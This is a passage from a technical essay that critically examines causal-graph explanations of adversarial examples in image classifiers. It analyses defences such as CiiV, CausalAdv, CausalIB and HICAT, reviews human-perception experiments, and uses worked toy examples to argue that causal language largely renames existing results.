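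A clearer example comes from text. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, draw a similar graph for film reviews. Professional reviewers use more jargon and also tend to be harsher, so jargon predicts a negative review. The graph then gives two different answers to the question of how likely a review is to be negative:

$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x), \qquad P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

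Suppose that 20% of reviewers are professionals, but they write 90% of the reviews that are full of jargon. Suppose also that when a text's content leaves the verdict open, professionals are negative 80% of the time and amateurs 40%. For a jargon-filled text of this kind, the observed probability of a negative review is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%. The interventional probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%, because a text set from outside carries no information about who wrote it. Adding jargon to a review can change $P(z \mid x)$, which affects the observed probability but not the interventional one.

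The two graphs imply different targets for a robust classifier. For Tang and colleagues, the target is $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. In the graph of Zhang and colleagues, no arrow leads from the image to the label, so intervening on the image leaves the probability of each label at its base rate, which on CIFAR-10 would be 10% whatever the image shows. A result that supports one graph therefore does not necessarily support the other.

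Tang and colleagues describe an attack as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the gap between the two probabilities for a wrong class $\hat{y}$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; P(Y = \hat{y} \mid X = x + \delta) - P(Y = \hat{y} \mid do(X = x + \delta))$$

They justify this by noting that a valid perturbation must not change what the image means, so the second term stays constant. But subtracting a constant cannot change which $\delta$ is best, so the formula picks the same perturbation as an ordinary attack. Its only causal content is the assumption that the second term is constant.

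Zhao and colleagues apply the do-formula to randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and averages the network's answers. They treat the noise as the confounder, so that averaging over it estimates $P(Y \mid do(x))$. This seems strained, because the defender draws the noise independently of the input and the label, so it cannot be a common cause of them. Smoothing guarantees a minimum distance that an attacker must move an input to change the averaged answer. This guarantee follows from the properties of Gaussian noise and does not require a causal graph.

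### Shapes, colour blocks and masks

To show an attacker exploiting a confounder, Tang and colleagues built a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel images of triangles, squares and circles, with 10,000 for training. Each image also contains small coloured blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Each block has an 80% chance of being blue in triangle images, green in square images and red in circle images, and a 10% chance of being each of the other two colours. Colour therefore correlates with the label, but shape always determines it.

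They then ran PGD on an ordinary network trained on these images. The attack mostly changed the colours of the blocks. It turned the blue blocks green in images of triangles, turned the red blocks green in images of circles, made images of squares red all over, and hardly changed the shapes. Against a network trained with their defence, it changed the shapes and left the colours largely unchanged.

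The experiment shows that the ordinary network relied on colour even though shape predicted the label perfectly, and that the attack changed the feature the network used. It provides little evidence about small perturbations, because the $\ell_\infty$ limit was 128/255, sixteen times the usual 8/255, chosen so that every attack would succeed. A change of 8/255 cannot turn a blue block green. At that limit the block colours seem to be robust features, and the correlation account would not attribute adversarial examples to them either.

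Real photographs raise a similar difficulty, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Keyboards often appear beside monitors and so confound monitor recognition, but no permitted attack can create or erase a keyboard. Tang and colleagues therefore limit $Z$ to fragile confounding patterns. This brings back part of the circularity they set out to remove, because deciding which confounders matter again requires knowing what a small perturbation can reverse.

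Their defence, CiiV, tries to remove the confounder's influence without observing it by using an instrumental variable, which is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the cause under study. The lottery for training places is one, because it changes who enrols but is unrelated to motivation. In CiiV the instrument is a mask that keeps many pixels near a chosen centre and few further out, roughly as the retina does. An extra loss term pushes the network's features to grow in proportion to how much of the image a mask leaves visible. Tang and colleagues assume that evidence from whole objects grows in this way and that evidence from fragile local patterns does not.

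On CIFAR-10, CiiV scores 86.89% on unmodified images. Under AutoAttack it keeps 43.23% at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit and 82.48% at the usual $\ell_2$ limit, while the paper's own baseline, a network trained adversarially with ten-step PGD, keeps 43.18% and 55.46%. The 82.48% may overstate CiiV's robustness, because the masking involves random noise, apparently at test time as well, and a perturbation computed for one random draw may fail on the next. Using one noisy exposure per image instead of averaging five raised accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 37.87% to 57.25%. The paper attributes this to stronger suppression of confounders, but noise that merely hinders the attack would have the same effect. No independent team appears to have re-tested the defence. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation* (2023) later extended the use of instrumental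 variables to adversarially trained networks, and *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* extended it to networks that compress their inputs.

### Whether people resist attacks by reasoning causally

Zhang and colleagues motivate their account by claiming that human perception is immune to adversarial attacks because people are more sensitive to causal relations than to statistical associations. They cite 2004 work by Gopnik and colleagues on causal learning in children, which is quite different from recognising an animal in a photograph. Zhao and colleagues repeat the claim, which also supports the graph, since a perturbation that changes a network's answer but no person's answer has presumably left content unchanged.

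People usually notice adversarial perturbations of the standard size. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants identified most perturbed images when the perturbation limit was 4/255 or higher, and over 80% of them at 8/255. Noticing a perturbation is different from being misled by it, but other experiments have found that perturbations also mislead people.

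Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were four times the usual size, at 32/255, and were designed to fool ten networks at once, some of them behind a layer that blurs the image as the retina does. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, which preserves its strength but misaligns it with the image. When the image belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, the perturbations generally did not change their answers.

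Much smaller perturbations also influence people's judgements, even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The perturbations ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and each of three experiments had about 390 participants. People favoured the version that networks also rated as more cat-like, by 3 to 5 percentage points over chance in one experiment and by 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. It persisted when the second version carried a mirror image of the same perturbation or a perturbation towards a third class, so a general loss of image quality cannot explain the bias.

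These are small effects on a forced choice between near-identical pictures. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a small perturbation must make a person see a picture of bananas as a crocodile, or as any other chosen class. None of these experiments came close to meeting it. Findings on more conspicuous images conflict. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of such images. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers.

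People are evidently much harder to fool than networks, but the comparison is uneven. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so every attack on people was designed for networks and happens to work on people too. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to construct.

The evidence that causal reasoning explains human robustness is weaker still. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias they found to statistical patterns of natural images that both people and networks respond to, which suggests that people do not simply filter such patterns out. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that robustness comes from the brain's feedback connections, which have little time to act in 63 milliseconds. *SAFER-AiD* (2025) attributes robustness to the sharp centre and blurred edge of human vision,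 eye movements and the brain's filling-in of missing detail, and reports that a defence modelled on them raises accuracy under several attacks. Even Tang and colleagues attribute human robustness to the way the retina samples an image, which they interpret as a causal intervention but which involves no reasoning by the viewer. The success of a defence modelled on human vision does not prove that the same mechanisms make people robust, so the question remains open. But none of these experiments tests causal reasoning, and the rival explanations do not require it.

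The content-and-style graph can still hold without this premise, because it needs only the weaker claim that small perturbations don't change whatever determines the label. The answers of people with unlimited time mostly support that claim. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it is only approximately true, as is the assumption of a fixed label in the min-max formula.

### What the two graphs predict

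Both graphs, like the correlation account, imply that an attack on one network should often work on others trained on similar data. Unlike the correlation account, the content-and-style graph also restricts how such attacks can work. If small perturbations work only through style, no transferable attack should work by reversing a fragile part of content, such as the fine texture of fur.

The confounder graph implies that transfer depends on shared confounders. Attacks that exploit a confounding pattern should therefore fail on a network trained on newly collected images in which that pattern no longer varies with the label. The correlation account also predicts this, because the pattern would no longer be useful. Tang and colleagues also expect similar classes to be easy to confuse because they share confounders. Their defended network kept 55.62% accuracy when PGD targeted the most likely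 wrong class and 74.37% when it targeted the least likely. This result fits their expectation, but similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also share content, which could also explain it.

The two accounts' predictions about adversarial training differ more. In the content-and-style graph, the training perturbations never change content, so the network should stop using the grass but continue using the fur. The correlation account predicts that it will stop using both. The graph has only one style variable, so it also suggests that adversarial training should reduce reliance on large-scale style, such as the colour of a background, although Zhang and colleagues could reply that they discuss only small perturbations. In the confounder graph, adversarial training imitates some confounding patterns with artificial noise and protects only against those. Robustness to one perturbation set should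 therefore transfer poorly to others, as the correlation account also predicts.

The predictions of the two graphs differ most clearly for data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to the training data. Suppose someone redraws the confounding pattern in every training image at random, regardless of the label. In the confounder graph, this cuts the link between the pattern and the label, so the network should stop using the pattern and become more robust. In the content-and-style graph, style is already independent of content, so drawing it at random changes only how common each style is. In the one-pixel image, a brightness of 1 with style 1 still means label 0, however common style 1 becomes. The association that Zhang and colleagues blame comes from the collider, and this augmentation does not remove it.

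Tang and colleagues report two results relevant to the confounder graph's prediction. A network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They explain that the second image can depend on the same confounder as the first, so the blend is not a valid instrument. RandAugment is harder for them to explain. It applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, which are independent of any confounder and can affect the prediction only through the image, so it appears to meet both conditions for an instrument. Yet RandAugment alone averaged 24.38% accuracy across unmodified images and four attacks, compared with 25.06% for ordinary training. They could plausibly answer that masks destroy fragile local patterns and RandAugment mostly does not, but that explanation relies on the fragility of the patterns and does not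 involve a confounder.

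## The objection that causal language renames known results

The complaint that causal language adds nothing to this subject predates both 2021 graphs. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li, and published the paper's reviews. The meta-reviewer, who weighs the individual reviews against each other, called the causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and advised the authors to choose the simplest formulation of their work.

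The paper's model, deep CAMA, is a generative network with a separate hidden variable for the manipulable causes of an image. According to the meta-reviewer, a reader could remove every causal notion without losing anything, because do-calculus on such a simple graph is the same as ordinary conditioning. The paper also never uses the model for a true intervention or a counterfactual.

Observing a variable and setting it support the same inferences if no arrows lead into it. In the gas grill example, nothing in the graph affects the knob, so

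$$P(\text{meat} \mid do(\text{knob} = \text{high})) = P(\text{meat} \mid \text{knob} = \text{high})$$

and writing "do" changes only the notation.

One of the four reviewers of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* described its model, deep CAMA, as a conditional variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative network, and asked for a comparison with an ordinary one. The rebuttal included one. According to the reviewer, deep CAMA did better under PGD, but the results on vertically shifted images were very close. The meta-reviewer added that deep CAMA classified less than half of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that a model may look robust simply because its accuracy on unmodified images is low. The other three reviewers were more favourable, and the meta-reviewer concluded that the paper's merits outweighed its problems.

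The point about notation doesn't apply directly to the graph of Zhang and colleagues, where arrows do lead into the perturbation $E$. Conditioning on $E = 0$ would select the images that the attacker left unchanged, whereas $do(E = 0)$ leaves every image unchanged. But the min-max formula already captures this distinction by treating $\delta$ as the attacker's choice. A better test of the objection is whether the graph contributes anything to the training method that Zhang and colleagues derive from it.

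### From the graph to a training objective

Their method, CausalAdv, tries to make labels go with images in the same way whether or not there is an attack, both overall and within each style:

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X})\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y \mid X, s),\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X}, s)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two distributions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. Nobody can compute these distances for real images, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with quantities that a network can minimise.

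They first take $d$ to be the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let $Q_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that the classifier predicts. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the natural and the adversarial distribution is at most the sum of their distances from $Q_\theta$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds each of these by $\sqrt{KL/2}$, where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference. Zhang and colleagues drop the square root and replace the divergence with the cross-entropy $CE$, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The first distance becomes

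$$CE(h(x + \delta), y) + \gamma\, CE(h(x), y)$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\delta$ is the worst perturbation that the attack finds, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable weight.

The same steps turn the second distance into a matching pair of terms for a second classifier $g$, the style head, which predicts the label from an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the image's style. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta, g} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[CE(h(x+\delta), y) + \gamma\, CE(h(x), y) + \lambda\big(CE(g(\mu(x+\delta)), y) + \beta\, CE(g(\mu(x)), y)\big)\Big]$$

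The first two terms train the main classifier on attacked and clean images, and the last two do the same for the style head.

Setting $\lambda = \gamma = 0$ leaves only the loss on attacked images, which is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

The objective also contains a close relative of TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from 2019. TRADES adds two terms: the ordinary loss on the clean image, and a penalty for any disagreement between the predictions for the clean image and for its attacked copy. The penalty doesn't use the label, and its weight sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. To recover it, Zhang and colleagues replace the label $y$ in their first term with the network's own prediction for the clean image, which is called a soft label because it spreads probability over several classes. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective is then

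$$CE(h(x+\delta), h(x)) + \gamma\, CE(h(x), y)$$

The first term is the sum of the TRADES penalty, which is the divergence between the two predictions, and the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how undecided the network is. The soft-label version differs from TRADES only by that entropy term.

These reductions don't support the causal graph. Any objective that adds $\lambda$ times a new term to an old loss gives back the old loss when $\lambda$ is zero. Both known methods also come from the first distance, and style appears only in the terms that both reductions delete. Deriving the methods requires only the aim of predicting the right labels for clean and attacked images.

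### How the style head works

If the graph contributes anything to the method, it must do so through the style head. A network's last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers $r(x)$, and the classifier multiplies this list by a weight matrix $W_c$ to get one score per class. Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as the estimated content. They estimate style as $W_s r(x)$ plus Gaussian noise, and choose $W_s$ as the orthogonal complement of $W_c$, so that

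$$W_s M W_c^\top = 0$$

where $M$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden values. This makes the estimated style uncorrelated with the class scores. If the hidden values follow a Gaussian distribution, the two are then also independent, as content and style are in the graph.

Suppose the hidden layer has two uncorrelated values, $r_1$ with variance 4 and $r_2$ with variance 1, and the class score is $r_1 + r_2$. The estimated style is then $r_1 - 4r_2$, because its covariance with the score is $4 - 4 = 0$. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, has 512 values in this layer, and CIFAR-10 requires only ten scores, which leaves up to 502 directions for style.

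The style head multiplies the estimated style by another weight matrix to predict the label. Averaging its loss over the Gaussian noise would normally take many random samples, but Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound that needs none. For correct class $i$, the bound adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w_j - w_i \rVert^2$ to the score of each rival class $j$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weights for the two classes. The style head must therefore favour the correct class by a margin.

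This construction uses only one fact about the graph, that content and style are independent, and this is a statistical fact. If style also caused the label, content and style could still be independent, and the same steps would give the same objective. The method therefore doesn't depend on the absence of an arrow from style to label, even though that absence is what makes relying on style a mistake in the causal account.

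The estimated style also need not correspond to backgrounds or textures, because "style" here means whatever is uncorrelated with the classifier's current scores. If the classifier relies on the grass behind a dog, the grass counts as content.

The training goal also conflicts with the construction's assumption that content and style are independent. The style head is trained to predict the correct label, which rewards the network for putting information about the label in the style directions, whereas a causal defence might be expected to remove it. If the style head and the main classifier both succeed, they agree far more often than chance, so the estimated content and style can't be independent. The method can be described more simply, without a causal graph, as training the network to predict the label a second time, under attack, from information that its first prediction leaves unused.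 This redundancy might well improve robustness.

### Deleting style from the graph

The graph could still explain adversarial vulnerability even if it adds little to the method. One way to check is to delete style from the graph and see whether an attack can still make the adversarial distribution differ from the natural one, a test that neither Zhang and colleagues nor the 2020 reviewers proposed. The attack still can, because the perturbation still depends on the label and the network.

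Suppose an image consists of two numbers, both caused by content. The first describes the animal's shape and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second describes its fur and is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A classifier that adds the first number to 40 times the second gives every cat a score of 3 and every dog −3, so it makes no mistakes on natural images. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can change a cat's numbers to 0.9 and −0.05, which gives a score of −1.1. This classifier gets every attacked image wrong, but one that used only shape would get them all right. The example therefore contains vulnerability that a better classifier would avoid, even though style affects neither number.

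If the causal graph keeps style but loses the arrows from the label and the network to the perturbation, the perturbation becomes a fixed change or random noise, not something chosen to fool a classifier. Random noise as large as a typical adversarial perturbation does little harm. The arrows that matter most for vulnerability therefore describe the attacker, which the correlation account also includes in its definition of a non-robust feature.

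The test doesn't show that style is irrelevant to attacks on real photographs. Most of the fragile features in photographs may come from things like backgrounds and lighting. But that is an empirical claim about which features are fragile, and it is built into the graph rather than derived from it.

### The gains and a missing control

Zhang and colleagues added the style head to standard adversarial training (CausalAdv-M) and to TRADES (CausalAdv-T). In the table, the best checkpoint is the saved version of the network chosen for its robust accuracy, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end of training. The first three columns are for ResNet-18, and the last is for the larger WRN-34-10. All attacks are on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

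| Method | Clean images, best checkpoint | 20-step PGD, best checkpoint | 20-step PGD, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 46.38% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.82% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.80% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 53.64% | 54.09% |

The gains seem real. CausalAdv-M's accuracy under PGD varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, and an attack that also targeted the style head lowered it by 0.14 points. The AutoAttack gains of about 2 and 1.6 points are the best evidence, because 20-step PGD is too weak. Extending it to 100 steps cut CausalAdv-M's last-checkpoint accuracy from 51.82% to 48.05%.

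The loss in clean accuracy depends on the version. CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD at its best checkpoint but loses 3.1 on clean images. CausalAdv-T loses almost no clean accuracy, and with a smaller weight on the style head it beats TRADES by 0.3 points on clean images and 0.4 under PGD.

It is much less clear that the gains come from the causal construction. The closed-form bound applies to a linear style head, which reached 53.36%, but the 54.44% in the table comes from a nonlinear one. Zhang and colleagues also dropped a square root from the derivation because they expected it to make little difference, and the version they tested with the square root reached 52.98%. The causal graph does not determine either choice, yet each changes the result by more than a point, when the whole gain is 2.5 points.

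The obvious control is an extra head of the same size without the causal construction. It could take a random selection of hidden directions, or all of them, as input and train on the same clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control. Their ablations test the style head's contribution by removing the head entirely, so the results can't separate the effect of the orthogonal complement from the effect of having a second head.

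An ordinary head may also help. Much of CausalAdv-M's advantage at the last checkpoint comes from reducing robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. TRADES, which has no style head, scores higher at that checkpoint (52.80% against 51.82%). Zhang and colleagues also cite a non-causal method based on normalisation that reached 53.74% under AutoAttack, within 0.4 points of CausalAdv-T.

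If an ordinary head worked as well, the construction would be unnecessary. If the ordinary head did worse, the orthogonal complement would matter, but the causal account would gain little support because the construction uses no causal arrow to or from the label.

### Two later causal defences

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, come closest to simply renaming the correlation account. They assume that an image's style is a non-robust feature and its content is a robust one. Their graph also makes style a common cause of the image and the prediction, the same role the confounder has in Tang and colleagues' graph.

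Their method, CausalIB, builds on the information bottleneck, which trains a network to keep only as much information about the image as it needs to predict the label. CausalIB adds random noise $r_i$ to a hidden layer and measures how much the output changes per unit of noise:

$$w_i = \frac{Y[x_{r_i}] - Y[x]}{r_i}, \qquad L_{causal} = \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

Hua and colleagues treat the noise as an instrumental variable and $w_i$ as an estimate of the causal effect of the image on the prediction. But the defender chooses the noise and knows the network, so $w_i$ is just the slope of the network's output in a particular direction. The extra loss penalizes differences in this slope between draws of noise, which makes the network's response smoother.

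This smoothing seems to help. On handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to 50/255, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 38.98% without the extra loss to 53.71% with it. But on CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues report only 35.89% under PGD and 28.7% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training reaches 61.20% under PGD. They tested the causal term by removing it, but did not compare it with a smoothness penalty that has no causal interpretation.

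Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, present a stronger defence, called HICAT. Some earlier methods train a network on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make it more confident in the correct label. Luo and colleagues found that these perturbations shift the network's attention from the object to the background, and that removing the background lowers accuracy for many ImageNet classes but barely affects or even raises it for others. HICAT therefore estimates how harmful the background is in each image, subtracts a corresponding share of the background's contribution from the class scores, and trains the network's predictions on attacked images to match the corrected scores.

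On CIFAR-10, HICAT scores 54.56% under AutoAttack and 85.92% on clean images. Its predecessor, DHAT, which always subtracts the background's whole contribution, scores 53.10% and 83.95%. When HICAT subtracts half of the contribution from every image, it scores 52.99% under AutoAttack, so the gain depends on adjusting the amount subtracted.

Luo and colleagues come closer than Zhang and colleagues to testing whether their construction matters. When they replaced HICAT's rough method of locating the object with a better segmentation model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.56% to 56.10%, which suggests that the choice of background pixels matters. But they didn't test random masks of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from masking regardless of which pixels are masked.

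Even if the masks matter, the word "causal" adds little to HICAT. The method treats the foreground as causal but keeps the background wherever it seems to help prediction. In the content-and-style graph, a background that doesn't determine the label is style, however well it predicts the label, and a robust network should ignore it. Choosing cues by whether they help prediction is closer to the correlation account.

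The score that guides this choice doesn't quite measure helpfulness either. Luo and colleagues fill the object with noise and compare a separate network's confidence in the correct label before and after:

$$b = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}$$

$s^+$ is the drop in confidence, $s^-$ is the rise, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only one of $s^+$ and $s^-$ can be above zero, so $b$ is usually close to either 1 or −1. If confidence falls from 90% to 10% without the object, the score is close to 1, which marks the background as supportive or neutral even though the background contributed little. A fall from 90% to 85% gives nearly the same score. A second network learns to predict these scores, which probably smooths them, but they mainly show whether the object adds confidence.

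CausalAdv and HICAT score 54.09% and 54.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about average for the models in Bunzel's 2026 survey and well below the best, which reaches 75.28%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training data. Adding 200,000 generated images to HICAT's training data raised the same network's score to 61.32%, a gain of 6.8 points, compared with the 1.5-point difference between HICAT and DHAT. The average scores therefore don't refute the causal explanation, though models can evidently reach high robust accuracy without relying on it.

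### What a causal derivation is worth without a new prediction

Defenders of the causal approach can reply that a theory may be useful without predicting anything new. CausalAdv puts adversarial training and a close relative of TRADES into one family and suggests a term that neither had, and adding that term improved both. The min-max formula is useful in similar ways.

Causal thinking can also suggest where to look. Luo and colleagues were looking for non-causal features when they measured how inverse adversarial examples shift attention to the background, and their finding would be useful even to someone who rejects the word "causal". In 2020, two reviewers of deep CAMA welcomed its method of adapting to unfamiliar manipulations at test time, and one called it novel, though both had reservations about other parts of the paper. I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the research, because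 a new regulariser that improves accuracy under AutoAttack is useful whatever idea led to it.

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their account explains why useful non-robust features exist. They argue that style variables "can be viewed as 'features'" because style correlates with the label once the image is known. This explains why such features are useful, but not why a small perturbation can reverse them, since large and stable parts of a scene can also be style. Explaining that still requires the comparison Ilyas and colleagues supplied between the size of the feature and the size of the permitted change.

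The renaming objection is therefore largely right about the training methods. Their objectives would be the same without the arrows that distinguish the causal account, so their success doesn't show that those arrows are correct. The objection is less convincing against the content-and-style graph, because the graph and the correlation account still predict different effects of adversarial training on reliance on grass and fur. Nobody tested that difference with any of these defences.

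## Whether non-robust features and style features are the same

The contrast between fur and grass is real only if style features and non-robust features are different features. Non-robust features are defined by a correlation and a perturbation set, and style features by arrows in a causal graph, but both definitions could still pick out the same features. Researchers often write as if they do. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, presents the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a case of causal feature selection, although their definitions contain no arrows. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) conjectures that modelling how labels give rise to features will make a network robust, on the grounds that attacks exploit non-causal features.

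Two small examples show that non-robust features and style features are not the same. Both use only the definitions already given, though neither comes from the published papers.

### Style that is independent of the label

Take the one-pixel image again, but let content $C$ and style $S$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The label is $Y = C$ and the image is $X = C + S$, which gives four equally likely cases:

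| Content and label | Style | Image |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

As before, style doesn't help predict the label across all images, but among images with $X = 0$ it predicts the label exactly, since $Y = -S$. Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this association.

However, a network cannot use the rule $Y = -S$. All images with $X = 0$ are identical, so the network gives them all the same answer and gets half of them wrong. The rule would help only someone who knew the style from another source.

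Suppose instead that the image shows content and style separately, so that $X = (C, S)$. A network can now recover the style from the image, but it can also recover the content, and therefore the label. Given the image, style is then no longer associated with the label. The same is true whenever an image determines its content. The path $S \to X \leftarrow C \to Y$ is still open, but an open path doesn't guarantee an association.

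Most photographs are close to this second case, since people can usually say with little doubt what a photograph shows. Zhang and colleagues assume that people still recognise the content after an attack. If they are right, the image nearly determines its content both before and after the attack, so the association in their explanation can only be weak.

In both versions of the example, and for any feature $f$ that depends on style alone,

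$$\mathbb{E}[Y f(S)] = \mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathbb{E}[f(S)] = 0$$

because style is independent of the label and features have mean zero. Such a feature is not useful, so it cannot be a useful non-robust feature. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that used only style would be right 10% of the time.

This undermines Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the relabelling experiment. They suggest that networks trained on seemingly mislabelled images do well on ordinary ones because they fit the association between style and label. But the graph implies that networks that had learned only style would do no better than chance. With permuted labels they reached 43.7% accuracy, so they must have learned something other than independent style.

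### Three ways to repair the graph

A defender of the causal account can keep the idea of style but change the causal graph in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions.

One way to make style predictive is to add a confounder, as Tang and colleagues do. Where a photograph is taken may affect both the animal in it and the background. Grass then predicts cows even though it doesn't cause the animal to be a cow, so style is useful on its own and a network can learn it. Redrawing the background at random removes its correlation with the animal.

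Another repair is to add an arrow from label to style. For example, a photographer told to photograph a cow might drive to a field to find one. Grass would again predict the label, and redrawing the background at random would again remove the correlation, so that experiment cannot distinguish this repair from the confounder. A lottery that assigns a random animal to each photographer, while the photographers stay where they are, could distinguish them. Grass will no longer predict the label if only the place linked animal and background, but it still will if photographers choose backgrounds to suit the animal. The prediction depends on an arrow, as in the lottery for training places. But this repair also makes content harder to distinguish from style. If the label stands for the species, it causes fur as well as grass, so the new arrow no longer separates the two.

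The last repair leaves the graph alone and lets features mix content and style. Suppose that an attacker can reverse the style but not the content, and consider the feature

$$f = \frac{C + 2S}{\sqrt{5}}$$

The feature's usefulness is $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, all of which comes from content. An attacker who sets the style to oppose the label lowers it to $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{5}$, about −0.45. The feature is therefore useful and non-robust, although style alone does not predict the label. Goh used the same kind of mixture to show that the definition is too broad.

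The permuted-label experiment counts against this repair. With two classes, every image gets the opposite label and the attack changes its style to match, so in the new training set style always agrees with the label and content never does. A network that learns to follow style gets half of the ordinary test images right, one that learns to invert content gets none right, and no weighted sum of the two does better than half. If the only features were such mixtures, test accuracy would therefore be at chance or worse. Ilyas and colleagues likewise replied that their experiment excludes mixtures, though this argument does not cover features that combine content and style in more complicated ways.

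Such combinations are easy to find in language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two reasons a model may misuse a word such as "not". The word may appear mostly in examples with one label, which is confounding. Or the model may fail to learn how the word interacts with the rest of the sentence, which can happen without confounding. How to test for misuse depends on whether the feature should affect the answer. A tester can swap a feature that should make no difference, such as which person a sentence names, and check that the answer stays the same. Removing "not" should often change the answer, so the tester keeps the word and varies the rest of the sentence. Under the definition of style, a word like "not" isn't a style feature, because it helps determine the label.

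Unlike simple mixtures, the confounder and the arrow from label to style can therefore explain why networks learn from relabelled images. But neither determines whether a small perturbation can reverse a feature.

### A fragile causal feature and a robust background

In the second example, an image consists of two numbers, and an attacker can change each by at most $\epsilon = 0.2$. The first number, $x_1 = 0.1y$, represents the fine texture of an animal's fur, which contains the information that determines the label $y$. The second, $x_2$, represents the background. It is either +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images but does not affect it.

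The fur feature, rescaled to variance one, is $10x_1 = y$, so its usefulness is 1. A change of 0.2 in $x_1$ moves the rescaled feature by 2, so its robust usefulness is $1 - 2 = -1$. The background feature already has variance one, and its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. A change of 0.2 reduces this to a robust usefulness of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. So the non-causal background feature is robust and the causal feature, fur, is not.

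Now suppose that someone redraws the background at random. Its usefulness falls from 0.8 to 0, while that of the fur stays at 1. An attack and a change of background therefore rank the two features in opposite orders:

| Classifier | Original images | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the fur feature | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of the background | 90% | 90% | 50% |

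With two more features, there is an example of all four combinations. Let $b$ be a variable that is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. The first number for each feature is its usefulness, and the second is its robust usefulness.

| | Robust at $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Non-robust at $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Body shape, $x = y$: 1 and 0.8 | Fine fur texture, $x = 0.1y$: 1 and −1 |
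| Non-causal | Large background, $x = b$: 0.8 and 0.6 | Faint background texture, $x = 0.1b$: 0.8 and −1.2 |

A feature's column depends on the size of the attack. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the fur has a robust usefulness of 0.5 and the faint background texture 0.3, so both move to the robust column. Neither changes rows, because the causal graph is the same. Conversely, if the background no longer correlates with the label in new photographs, both non-causal features become useless, even though their size and the attacker's limit stay the same.

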